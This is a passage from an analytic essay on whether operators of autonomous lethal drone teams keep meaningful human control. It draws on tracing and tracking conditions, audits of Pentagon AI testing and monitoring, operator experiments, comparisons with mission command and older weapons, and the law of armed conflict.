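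| The operator checks everything, launches in the quiet box, and a drone still hits a lorry | Perhaps nobody | No, if the risk was acceptable |
| The commander deletes the clinic's exclusion zone to reach a launcher beside it | Yes, the commander | Not necessarily |

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are persuasive about the engineer and the commander. Whoever organised the purchase of the drones failed to make sure the trial results reached their users. But the further back we have to look for a culprit, the weaker that person's connection to the people on the bus. The rule about foresight also applies to a procurement official who left a line out of a contract three years ago, and that official could hardly have foreseen six civilian deaths in this box.

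Their approach also draws attention to the period before launch. A control gap exists as soon as the army has the drones and intends to use them where the risk is too high, so an inspector could find the gap before anyone dies.

### Remedies, and what audits have found

The most direct remedy is to tell the operator what the trial results imply for the mission. "Expect about six of twelve strikes to hit other vehicles" is much more useful than "95% accurate". The software could calculate the figure from the operator's vehicle count and display it before authorization, but experiments are needed to find out how operators use such figures under pressure.

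The figure is reliable only if the tests behind it are. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the Pentagon's weapons-testing policies with the practice of leading companies. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely left out early involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing and continuous feedback from users. The Navy rejected a recommendation to formalise that feedback, citing existing policy that directs programmes to work with operational testers and the fleet. User feedback matters for tracing because operators are the people most likely to notice that the drones have begun to flag pipes.

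The evidence also goes out of date. Suppose the enemy starts mounting pipes on lorries and the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 6%. In the busy box, wrong strikes would rise from about six to about nine. Unless someone monitors the drones in service, the operator will go on seeing the old figure, and nobody will be in a position to understand what the drones can now do.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined a sample of Pentagon AI projects that included automatic target recognition. The Pentagon's guidance encourages real-time monitoring, but according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.

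Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026, and some of the ten were at an early stage. An answer of "don't know" also does not mean that nobody will monitor the project. But if officials who help to build a project cannot say whether anyone will monitor it in use, an operator who later uses it is unlikely to know either.

One named person could be responsible for approving each play, keeping its error rates current and withdrawing it if they get worse. That would prevent the engineer and the commander from each assuming that the other had dealt with the problem. The named person would need the authority to withdraw the play, or they would only be someone to blame.

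The Pentagon has had trouble keeping responsibilities clear at a much higher level. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the GAO found the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that the working council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told the auditors that, during this gap, they had run into problems that closer collaboration could have eased. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, said at a hearing in 2025 that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". This evidence does not concern drone plays directly, but it suggests that an owner's name in a file is of little use unless someone also keeps the post filled.

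Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend training for both sub-conditions, because commanders need to learn what the weapon can do and to regard its actions as their own. A good exercise for drone operators would let them authorize the play in a simulated busy box and then go through the wreckage vehicle by vehicle. Training cannot make up for missing test results, because an operator who has practised only with a simulator's optimistic error rate will be confident in a figure that is too low.

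A log of who designed the play, who chose each setting, who last updated the map and who authorized the launch would make tracing much quicker after a strike. It would also show which settings nobody chose for the mission. If the log attributes all 60 values to the operator because the operator pressed "start", investigators will trace the confidence score to the operator, even if the operator never saw it. The log should record who set each value and whether the operator saw the important ones.

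In the example, the operator has a map, a target class and a time limit, but no estimate of wrong strikes. Unless someone else in the chain has made that estimate and accepts responsibility for the launch, the play fails the tracing condition on the strict reading. Adding a one-sentence estimate to the screen could change that if the operator accepts responsibility for the launch. The operator might still launch into the busy box, in which case the drones would pass the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition.

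## What experiments show about operators of drone teams

An on-screen estimate of wrong strikes helps only if operators read it, believe it and let it affect their decision. The tracing condition requires someone who understands both the drones (sub-condition (a)) and their own responsibility (sub-condition (b)). To recall the drones, an operator must also notice in time that something has gone wrong. Researchers have tested operators of robot teams for more than twenty years, but mostly to find out how many machines one person can handle.

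### Plays in simulation

Early evidence on play-calling came from the computer game RoboFlag. In three experiments, reported in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) had people supervise up to eight simulated robots that tried to capture the flag of an equal-sized team. Participants could call automated plays, set waypoints by hand, or do both, depending on the interface. The flexible interface, which allowed both, improved performance.

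Someone who chooses between a play and manual control needs some idea of what the play will do, so the result is loosely relevant to sub-condition (a). But a player can capture the flag without being able to say beforehand how a play might fail, and a failed play in the game doesn't kill anyone.

In *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (2005), Furukawa modelled a trade-off in RoboFlag in which more flexible control came with more mental workload, meaning the attention and effort a task requires.

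*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses "neglect tolerance" to study how many robots one person can manage. Neglect tolerance is roughly the time a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far. If each drone can go 55 seconds without attention and then needs 5 seconds of it, one operator can look after 1 + 55/5 = 12 drones in turn. That number depends on what counts as performance. If only destroyed launchers count, the operator could ignore the twelve drones for the whole 40 minutes, even while they were hitting lorries.

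The US Air Force later built plays into a control station called IMPACT. In a typical play, the operator named a task and a place, such as surveillance of a building, and the software chose the vehicle and the route. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that the station helped one operator effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles that defended a base. The two experiments had only fourteen participants in total. In the first, seven volunteers from an Air Force base trained for about an hour, then directed six air, ground and sea vehicles for 20 minutes, calling about five plays each. One volunteer did not finish.

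A remote colleague, simulated by the experimenters, interpreted the camera images for the operators. An operator could therefore do well without knowing what the machines might mistake for a threat. The results bear on whether operators can direct a team's movements, which is part of sub-condition (a), but not on whether they understand how the team recognises targets.

### One commander and a hundred robots

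Field evidence comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested robot swarms at army training sites built to look like towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two commanders at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

Except in the last shift, one commander at a time ran the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles. The commander started a prepared mission plan and then added tasks, and the software usually chose the vehicles for each task. In Oregon State University's account, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

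The figure of a hundred includes simulated vehicles. On 16 November, with visitors watching, one commander had 91 real vehicles ready and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not necessarily all at once.

An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%, or about half an hour out of 17 hours) counted as overload. Adams and colleagues give 3.19%, which is 377 divided by the 11,804 estimates in the normal range. But overload came in bursts and occurred in eight of the 12 shifts.

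| Shift | Longest unbroken overload | What the commander was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, visitors present | 2 min 10 s | Giving tasks to large groups of vehicles, some of which then blocked each other |
| 16 November, visitors gone | 3 min 35 s | Working out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries |
| 17 November | 4 min 15 s | Trying to issue orders while the system kept failing |

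In the last two cases, the commander was trying to find out what the swarm was doing or to get an order through to it. An operator who wants to recall armed drones has to do both.

The 3.1% figure is also uncertain. The headset had no eye tracker, so the visual workload came from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, but following the swarm by eye was probably a large part of the job. The noise meter failed in every shift. Stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort, and the commanders usually rated their workload lower than the algorithm's estimates.

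Both commanders had been helping to develop the system since 2017. They probably knew its weaknesses far better than an operator using someone else's play would, so the exercise is close to a best case for sub-condition (a).

The targets were also easy to identify. Printed tags stood for hostile fighters, bombs and non-combatants, and a vehicle that read a tag looked up what it represented. The exercise included no ambiguous objects, such as a lorry that looks like a launcher. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system recognising real objects may make more false identifications, and that handling them may add to the commander's workload.

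Workload is also a poor guide to how much a decision matters. One commander reported that mission plans took little work but that anxiety was high at the start, because "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences". Authorizing a lethal play is similar, since the operator makes a few selections and presses "start". An operator could have a normal heart rate while doing this and not know that six of the twelve strikes will go wrong.

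### Noticing in time

The OFFSET exercise included something close to an emergency recall. On 17 November, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, the commander launched the mission plan at 13:31. Almost immediately, drones of one older model began falling out of the sky. Colleagues asked the commander to recall them, but the commander could not issue orders until the vehicles' position data returned. The commander began recalling that model at 13:37.

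The commander knew about the problem and people on the ground were asking for a recall, but the recall still took six minutes to begin. In the lethal play, six minutes is 15% of the flight, long enough for the drones to make several strikes. The case shows how a recall can fail even when somebody has noticed the problem, but it does not measure how quickly an operator would notice a wrong strike with nobody nearby.

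Operators need current information to notice what is happening. During one period, the commanders kept assigning tasks even though they knew the position data was at least 30 seconds old. "We were flying blind," one of them said. In 30 seconds, a lorry travelling at 30 km/h covers 250 m, nearly the radius of the circles around the three protected sites.

Live video would help an operator see what a drone is about to hit, but the OFFSET team did not find it very useful outdoors in earlier exercises. The pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited, and vehicles often lost contact. There was no link at all inside buildings.

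This also bears on the escalation triggers that would make drones refer doubtful targets to a person. On 16 November, a commander created and issued fourteen orders in about two minutes, so an operator seems to have time to answer nineteen questions in 40 minutes. But the operator needs a good view of each vehicle to answer well, and without one may simply accept the drone's classification. Interruptions also add to the workload. Both commanders reported that talking to colleagues outside the headset did so, and one mentioned the effort of switching attention.

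Software can do some of the operator's monitoring. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* describes how IMPACT monitors a running play and alerts the operator if, for example, a vehicle will be late. Detecting a family beside a launcher is much harder than calculating an arrival time.

The last OFFSET shift produced unplanned evidence about tracing. Both commanders ran the swarm together, and the log did not record which of them gave each order, because the designers had not expected two commanders. One commander also had trouble telling which of them had caused events near the boundary between their areas. If a vehicle had hurt someone there, investigators could not have identified the responsible commander from the log.

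### How far operators trust the machines

Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that if automation is to save people any mental effort, in most circumstances they cannot be aware of everything it is doing and why. If he is right, sub-condition (a) cannot require the operator of twelve drones to follow each drone's processing, and the operator has to judge how far to rely on the drones.

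People can trust a machine's advice too much, which is called automation bias, or distrust it, which is called algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that earlier research found people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. This would be reassuring for lethal decisions if it also held for trained operators under time pressure.

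Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a human or an AI decision aid to test how knowledge of AI affects trust. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

This suggests that a short course could make a cautious novice over-confident. But the experiment compared different people, so it cannot show how training changes any one person.

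The participants also responded to whether the researchers described the aid as highly competent or less so. A label such as "95% accurate" is the same kind of description, and may raise an operator's trust without adding to their understanding.

The study is relevant to sub-condition (a) because someone who over-trusts the drones has a false view of what they can do. But its participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They also judged individual cases, which the operator of the lethal play never does.

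### Orders in ordinary language

Operators may increasingly tell drones what to do in ordinary sentences instead of choosing from a menu. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes Anura, a product from the American company Primordial Labs that lets users give tasks to uncrewed systems by speaking. The article is a trade report and gives no evidence of how well users understand what their instructions will lead to.

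The Air Force tried voice commands in the first IMPACT experiment. Only two of the operators used them during the mission, and they clicked the mouse to confirm each play. The software misrecognised about 22% of the words in commands it was designed to recognise.

Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but software can recognise every word of an order and still misinterpret it. If the operator says, "Clear the launchers out of that valley," the software has to decide whether this includes burnt-out launchers and the lorries that carry missiles, how long the attack may last, and how confident a drone must be before it strikes. A menu at least shows the operator that these settings exist, whereas a spoken order could hide them completely.

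The system could read its interpretation back before the operator authorizes the play. That would help with sub-condition (a) only if operators notice a wrong interpretation. Experimenters could test this by changing one limit in the read-back, such as extending the flight from 40 minutes to 90, and counting how many operators object.

### A direct test of understanding

None of these experiments measured whether an operator understood a lethal authorization. An experiment measuring that would need operators who had not built the system, a play with known error rates, and questions whose answers the experimenters can calculate.

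Suppose 120 trained operators each take charge of the twelve drones in a simulator. The experimenters assign them at random to three groups of 40, which see different information on the authorization screen:

- "95% accurate";
- "finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles";
- a forecast for the chosen area, such as "expect about six of twelve strikes to hit other vehicles".

Each operator then considers three areas in random order, with ten launchers among 20, 100 and 500 vehicles. For each area, the operator predicts how many strikes will hit something other than a launcher. The correct answers are about 0.2, just under 2 and about 6, respectively. An operator who thinks "95% accurate" means that 95% of strikes hit launchers will answer 0.6 for all three areas.

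Operators in the third group could copy the forecast, so everyone should also face a fourth area. There, the experimenters tell operators that pipes mounted on lorries have tripled the false alarms, but leave the old information on the screen. With 500 vehicles, the right answer is now about nine. Operators do not have to arrive at nine, but anyone who still answers six has not understood where the forecast came from.

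Half the operators should make their predictions before they authorize the play, and the other half after they authorize it but before they learn the result. Asking people to predict deaths may make them think about deaths they would otherwise have ignored, and an operator in the field will have no experimenter to prompt them.

The same sessions could cover the rest of what tracing and recall need.

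| What the experimenters do | What they record | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a surrendering crew, a launcher inside an exclusion zone, and a ceasefire with the link down | Whether the operator predicts correctly if the drones will strike | Sub-condition (a) |
| Make the launchers empty in one session and about to fire on a city in another | Whether the decision to launch changes | Whether the operator uses what they know |
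| Show a family stopping beside a launcher on one drone's video | Whether the operator recalls the drones before the strike | Noticing in time |
| Cut the link without an alarm | Whether the operator realises that recall no longer works | Noticing in time |
| Ask who would owe a dead driver's family an explanation, and for what | Whether the operator mentions their own decisions | Sub-condition (b) |

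Most of the simulated flights should be uneventful, because operators who expect an emergency every time will watch more closely than they would in service. Each operator can therefore provide only one or two useful recalls, so the experiment needs many operators. Detecting a rise in timely recalls from 50% to 80% takes about 40 people per group by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), so samples of two commanders or fourteen participants are far too small.

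Sub-condition (b) is the hardest to test, because operators may know what they are expected to say. The experimenters could ask the question about the driver's family before the launch, and again after showing the operator the wrecked lorry. Assessors who do not know each operator's group would then compare the two answers. If an operator wrote "I chose to launch with that much traffic" beforehand and "the software misidentified it" afterwards, their acceptance of responsibility was probably weak.

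Everyone taking part in a simulation knows that no drivers will die. A field version could use hired drivers, dummy launchers and drones that photograph their targets instead of striking them. The recognition errors would then be real, but the operator still would not have killed anyone. Experimenters cannot ethically have operators kill people, so even a good result would leave some doubt about how operators behave when the strikes are real.

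The tracing condition requires understanding from a particular person behind each attack, so an average across operators would not satisfy it. If 70% of operators passed, about three launches in ten would still come from an operator who had not understood the play, and these would fail the condition unless someone else in the chain had understood it. An army would have to require each operator to pass the test, and repeat it whenever the software or the traffic in the area changed.

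## Delegating to a drone team compared with delegating to soldiers

Armies let officers send out a platoon with only a goal, without requiring them to predict its mistakes. If the officer remains in control under such an order, the operator of the twelve drones can reasonably ask why a lethal play should have to meet a stricter standard.

### Mission command and the parity argument

Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them choose how. The US Army's manual on the subject, *ADP 6-0* (2019), traces it to reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena. The reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Commanders therefore gave these officers a goal, resources and a time frame, and expected them to adapt when the situation changed, even if that meant departing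 from earlier instructions.

In the manual's American example, from April 1864, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Johnston and damage the enemy's war resources as much as he could. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan, and Sherman replied with it six days after the date on Grant's letter.

A defender of lethal plays can argue from this practice that drones and soldiers are on a par:

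1. A commander who gives competent subordinates a goal and limits, and leaves them to choose the means, remains in control of the operation.
2. Authorizing a lethal play is like giving such an order in every respect that matters for control.
3. So an operator who authorizes a lethal play remains in control of the operation.

Michael (2020), a US Air Force major writing at the Army's staff college, comes close to this argument in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He calls the principles of mission command, including competence, mutual trust and a clear statement of the commander's intent, a wise approach to employing such weapons. In his view, the commander's orders and intent would determine how much initiative a weapon has, as they do for a subordinate.

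The first premise is plausible, except that a soldier who murders a prisoner against orders is acting outside the commander's control. The US Army holds that commanders "remain solely responsible and accountable for the actions of their subordinates", but this rule covers who answers to superiors, and courts still punish the murderer. Commanders can give a goal and still keep control because most subordinates do what its purpose requires and refrain from what any decent order would forbid. The argument therefore depends on whether the drones are like such subordinates.

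### What soldiers add to an order

Suppose the commander sends twelve soldiers into the box instead of twelve drones. One of them reaches a launcher and finds the crew with their hands up. Her orders do not mention surrender, but she holds her fire because she already knows she must not shoot people who have surrendered. The drones can at best transmit somebody else's reasons, as they do when they keep out of the circle the operator drew around the clinic.

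This difference alone does not refute the second premise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a system to understand morality, so drones that reliably transmit the right reasons can satisfy the tracking condition. The soldier has the advantage when the order leaves out a reason, as it does with most reasons that arise after authorization.

Soldiers' advantage over drones is greatest when the radio fails. Under mission command, subordinates who cannot reach their commander must depart from orders that no longer fit the situation while staying within the commander's intent, so losing contact makes their own judgement more important. Drones that lose contact must either abort or carry on with an order that may be out of date.

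In July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones in Sicily. Small groups set up roadblocks, cut communication lines and attacked enemy positions wherever they had landed, because they knew their purpose was to shield the landing by sea. If the wind blew twelve drones out of their box, they could only stop or fly back, because their operator gave them a box and a target class but no purpose.

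The operator could write the drone team a longer order. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt expects orders to machines to spell out many more options than orders to people, who can interpret what they are told. But detail is a poor substitute for judgement, even when people are carrying out the plan. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British forces to disaster.

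Soldiers can also question or refuse an order, though people disagree about how far this goes. The Australian Army Research Centre notes that, on some readings, mission command even implies a right to disobey orders that subordinates judge inappropriate, though they must still act within their superior's intent. Few people doubt that soldiers should refuse a plainly criminal order. Dash Dalrymple warns in a 2024 thesis, as summarised in Air University's literature guide *Mission Command*, that delegating decisions to AI could remove this ethical check.

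Soldiers' ability to refuse orders can be a useful check even when each soldier is unlikely to refuse. Suppose the commander orders an attack on the occupied clinic, and each of the twelve soldiers has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. In reality soldiers follow each other's lead, so the figure could be much lower. One refusal may not stop the attack, but it makes the crime harder to keep secret. Twelve drones with the same software will all make the same choice, and they will all obey if nobody programmed a ground for refusal.

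Refusal matters to the tracking condition because it lets someone else's better reasons affect the attack when the commander's are bad. Questions matter to the tracing condition because a soldier who asks "What about the lorries?" may lead the commander to find out what sub-condition (a) requires the commander to know. Sherman's written plan similarly let Grant check whether Sherman had understood him. Drones can read their settings back, but they will not say that an order seems strange. Even Michael thinks a person's spoken reply or body language is better than "a blinking green light" when the guidance is hard to program.

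Finally, a soldier can be held responsible for what she does. If she shoots the driver of the lorry with the steel pipe, investigators can ask her what she saw and why she fired. She understands her rifle and knows that others can blame her, so she probably meets both parts of the tracing condition for that shot. The commander may meet them for the operation. After a drone strike, the person who comes closest to meeting both parts is an operator who never saw the lorry. If the engineer and the commander each have half of the relevant knowledge, there may be nobody who meets both.

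### Soldiers also err, panic and disobey

A defender of the parity argument can object that this compares real drones with ideal soldiers. Real soldiers get tired and misidentify people. Some fire at an approaching car because they are frightened, and some take revenge for a dead friend. Devitt borrows a distinction between "bad apples", who know how they should behave and deliberately do otherwise, and "mad apples", who no longer have a clear sense of what they ought to do, partly because of what war has done to them. Drones have neither problem, since they do not panic and cannot decide to ignore an exclusion zone.

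Suppose that in the quiet box, where the drones would wrongly flag 0.2 vehicles on average, a frightened platoon would fire on three civilian lorries. The drones would then respond better than the soldiers to the strongest reason in the box, the reason not to attack civilians, and this should count in their favour under the tracking condition. A commander who sent the platoon anyway, for the sake of human judgement, would have to justify that choice to the lorry drivers.

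But the reply shows only that drones can respond better than soldiers to some reasons. Frightened soldiers respond unreliably to surrender, while these drones never respond to it. If a drone team must meet a separate minimum for each serious reason, recognising lorries well cannot make up for ignoring surrender. One soldier may also recognise a lorry that another has mistaken for a launcher, while drones with the same software are likely to make the same mistake. A bad apple's crimes can still be traced to that soldier. If a mad apple is not responsible, investigators can ask who sent an exhausted soldier out on patrol.

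| Consideration | Who does better | Condition it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing reasons that the order left out | Soldiers | Tracking |
| Refusing a criminal order | Soldiers | Tracking |
| Asking questions that inform the commander | Soldiers | Tracing |
| Answering for one's own shots | Soldiers | Tracing |
| Freedom from panic, fatigue and revenge | Drones | Tracking |
| Keeping to the commander's limits | Drones | Tracking, if the limits are good ones |

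Mission command itself offers a way to settle the comparison, because it gives different subordinates different amounts of freedom. The US Army tells commanders to decide how much to delegate by considering, among other things, the unit's training, how much they trust it, and how legally and ethically ambiguous the situation is. It also requires them to identify decisions they may not delegate. A sensible commander would not let a platoon that could not recognise a surrender operate at its own discretion in a populated area.

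By the same standard, the operator may give the drones a goal only where the order can contain nearly all the reasons likely to matter. That might be possible in a closed stretch of desert, but not in the box with 500 vehicles. Michael similarly holds that a weapon operating with little human oversight would need to be programmed with the orders, the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the law, together with the logic to judge whether an attack is legal. The drones in the example have only a target class, a map and a clock, so for them the second premise is false in most places where people live.

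### Weapons that respond to almost nothing

The parity argument compares drones with soldiers, who are more discerning. One can also compare drones with much less discerning weapons, which armies have used for decades.

| Weapon | What it responds to after release | How long the human decision has to hold good |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at an identified aircraft | The aircraft's heat or radar reflection | Seconds |
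| Automatic close-in defence gun on a warship | Fast objects approaching the ship | As long as the crew leaves it switched on |
| The twelve drones | Vehicles that look like launchers, the map and the clock | Up to 40 minutes |
| Loitering munition that hunts air defences | Signs of an air-defence system | Over an hour in some cases |
| Anti-personnel mine | Pressure or a tripwire | Years, sometimes decades |

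The homing missile is the easiest case. It cannot distinguish an enemy aircraft from an airliner, but the pilot has just done so, and very little can change before the missile arrives. The missile and the pilot together therefore respond to the relevant reasons, although the missile alone responds to almost none.

A ship's close-in gun chooses its targets without anyone judging each one. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so the crew would hardly have time to choose targets themselves. They control the gun by deciding where and when to switch it on. In the open sea during an attack, a fast object heading for the ship is nearly always a missile, so speed and direction are good stand-ins for the morally relevant facts. Near a busy airport, the same gun with the same settings could fire at an airliner.

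The stand-in can also fail in the right setting. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's Falklands example, the defence system mistook an enemy missile for a friendly one. Michael stresses that trained people watch defensive systems closely and can quickly intervene. This helps, but it does not always prevent errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

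Limiting the setting works for some offensive weapons too. Devitt lists smart torpedoes that disable a ship among the less controversial uses of autonomy, because there is less chance of unintended harm. Michael makes a similar point about weapons under the sea, where they are unlikely to meet a civilian submersible, and about the sentry robots that South Korea has placed along the demilitarized zone. (South Korea says that a person has to supervise them, though some documents describe them as fully autonomous.)

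An anti-personnel mine is the worst case. Any footstep can set it off, including a child's. Its operator cannot recall it, and it stays armed after a ceasefire or the end of the war. An army can compensate for a while by fencing, marking and guarding the minefield and recording where each mine lies, so that the fence keeps out civilians, whom the mine cannot distinguish from soldiers. Mines that disarm themselves after a few days reduce the problem further. But fences fall down, maps get lost, and a retreating army cannot guard the minefields it leaves behind.

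Mines also show how tracking can fail while tracing succeeds. An officer who leaves an unmarked minefield beside a village can foresee that villagers will probably step on the mines, so a death ten years later still traces to the officer. Tracking fails because a mine responds only to weight.

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, and most states have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. Most people on both sides of the debate accept that a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, but they disagree about whether armies will maintain minefield fences and records in a real war, and whether the mines' defensive value justifies the risk if they don't. Similar questions apply to the drones' exclusion zones, since an out-of-date map,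 like a fallen fence, can leave civilians unprotected.

### Are the conditions too demanding?

These cases help answer the objection that the tracking and tracing conditions exclude too much. An artillery shell cannot respond to surrender either. According to the objection, if this inability puts the drones outside meaningful human control, the same is true of most modern warfare, including attacks that nearly everyone accepts.

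The objection fails because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to the whole decision-making system, not to the munition alone. When an observer watches a crossroads and calls for fire, the observer responds to the relevant reasons, and the shell lands perhaps half a minute later. A surrender is unlikely in that half-minute, but much more likely while a drone team searches 100 square kilometres for 40 minutes with nobody watching. Artillery can also meet the tracing condition. An officer meets both parts of it by knowing roughly how far shells stray and which people live near the crossroads, and by accepting responsibility for the order.

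Some accepted military practices discriminate far less well than the drones would. Armies have, for example, fired shells at map coordinates for hours without an observer, hoping to catch enemy traffic. In the busy box, about 49% of the drones' strikes would hit launchers, compared with about 2% for shells that hit vehicles at random. A defender of the drones could argue that anyone who tolerates unobserved fire has to tolerate the drones.

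A more sensible conclusion is that neither the drone team nor the unobserved shelling is under meaningful human control in a box full of civilian traffic. People who thought such shelling acceptable may have been wrong, and a condition that no established practice could fail would be useless as a standard. The objection does show, however, that whoever sets the missing threshold for how responsive drones must be has to apply the same minimum to artillery, or explain why machines should meet a higher one.

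### Being killed by a machine's decision

One possible explanation is that leaving the choice of whom to kill to a machine is wrong in itself, no matter how well machines come to perform. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list this among the main ethical objections to autonomous weapons, separately from the responsibility gap, and attribute it to the Holy See, among others.

Suppose that in the quiet box the drones destroy a launcher and kill its crew of three. The crew were soldiers preparing to fire, the drones had checked for civilians and signs of surrender, and the operator understood the risks and accepted responsibility for the attack. Even if the tracking and tracing conditions are both met, nobody considered whether these three people should die.

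Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* opens with a passage in which Peter Asaro requires the person who verifies targets and initiates lethal force to be trained, informed and accountable, and to have "sufficient time to be deliberative". Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack morality and mortality. He also objected that delegation removes a moment of human deliberation before a killing.

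Sparrow gives the objection a different basis in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He adapts Thomas Nagel's idea that people owe even their enemies a minimal personal relationship, in which an attacker can justify the attack by something about the target, such as the threat they pose. Sparrow thinks a machine that picks its own targets breaks this relationship. He grants that autonomous targeting in restricted settings is easier to defend than critics usually allow, and that what counts as respect depends partly on convention.

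The most common reply is that ordinary weapons have the same problem. A shell that lands in a trench kills people whom the gunners never saw and nobody considered individually. Heyns and Asaro can answer that a person at least judged that trench to be a target at that time, whereas the drone operator judged only a type of vehicle. On this answer, the drones differ from observed artillery fire, but very little from shelling a map reference for hours.

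Another reply is that the operator made the morally relevant decision, to destroy the launchers in the box, and the drones only carried it out. This fits the tracing condition well because it attributes the deaths to a human. Sparrow could respond that deciding about a category does not create a relationship with the people who turn out to belong to it.

A third reply is that if the drones would kill fewer lorry drivers than a frightened platoon, refusing to use them out of respect for the launcher's crew means that more drivers die. It is also hard to see how a driver shot by a panicking soldier dies with more dignity than one killed by a drone. Those who hold the objection on principle will not accept this reply, because they think that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they save lives. But then they have to say how many additional deaths they would accept to uphold the principle.

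Meeting the tracking and tracing conditions does not answer the dignity objection, which concerns what the attacker owes the person killed. The objection partly overlaps with tracking, because a crew attacked by drones that cannot recognise surrender cannot save their lives by choosing to surrender. But drones that recognised every surrender would still kill people whom nobody had considered.

The tracking condition could include the objection by counting "a person must judge each killing" as one of the relevant moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this, since they expect people to disagree about which reasons are relevant. But the condition would then in effect ban lethal plays, and the dignity argument alone would have to justify the ban.

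## What the conditions add to the law of armed conflict

States could ban lethal plays by treaty, for example out of respect for the people killed, but they have not. For now, the operator of the twelve drones must follow the same law as a gunner or a pilot. If that law already forbids every launch that fails the tracking or tracing condition, the conditions may explain the law but do not add to it.

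### What the law requires

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye, among others, have not joined it, but most states accept its central rules as customary law, which binds everyone.

| Rule | What it requires | In the lethal play |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Article 48) | Attackers must direct operations only against military objectives | The drones may strike launchers but not civilian lorries |
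| No indiscriminate attacks (Article 51(4)) | Attackers must aim at a specific military objective, with a weapon they can direct at it and whose effects they can limit | The operator needs good grounds to expect the strikes to hit launchers |
| Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) | Expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | The operator must weigh expected deaths against the value of destroying the launchers |
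| Verification (Article 57(2)(a)(i)) | Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military | Someone must find out what else drives through the box |
| Choice of means (Article 57(2)(a)(ii)) | They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, as far as feasible | An operator who could use drones that abort when the link fails needs a reason to use others |
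| Cancellation (Article 57(2)(b)) | Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive | The operator must recall the drones on seeing that they are about to hit a bus |

The duty to cancel gives the people in the box little protection once the link fails. After that, nothing about the strikes becomes apparent to the operator, so failing to recall the drones does not breach the duty. Their protection then depends on the earlier duty to choose suitable drones.

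Under the law of armed conflict, whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attackers could reasonably have known when they acted. A careful attack that kills civilians through bad luck can be lawful, and a careless one can be unlawful even if it kills nobody.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has an international mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, applies that law to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). In the ICRC's view, machines can carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if someone activates a weapon to hit troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or activates a weapon without knowing which other objects could trigger it.

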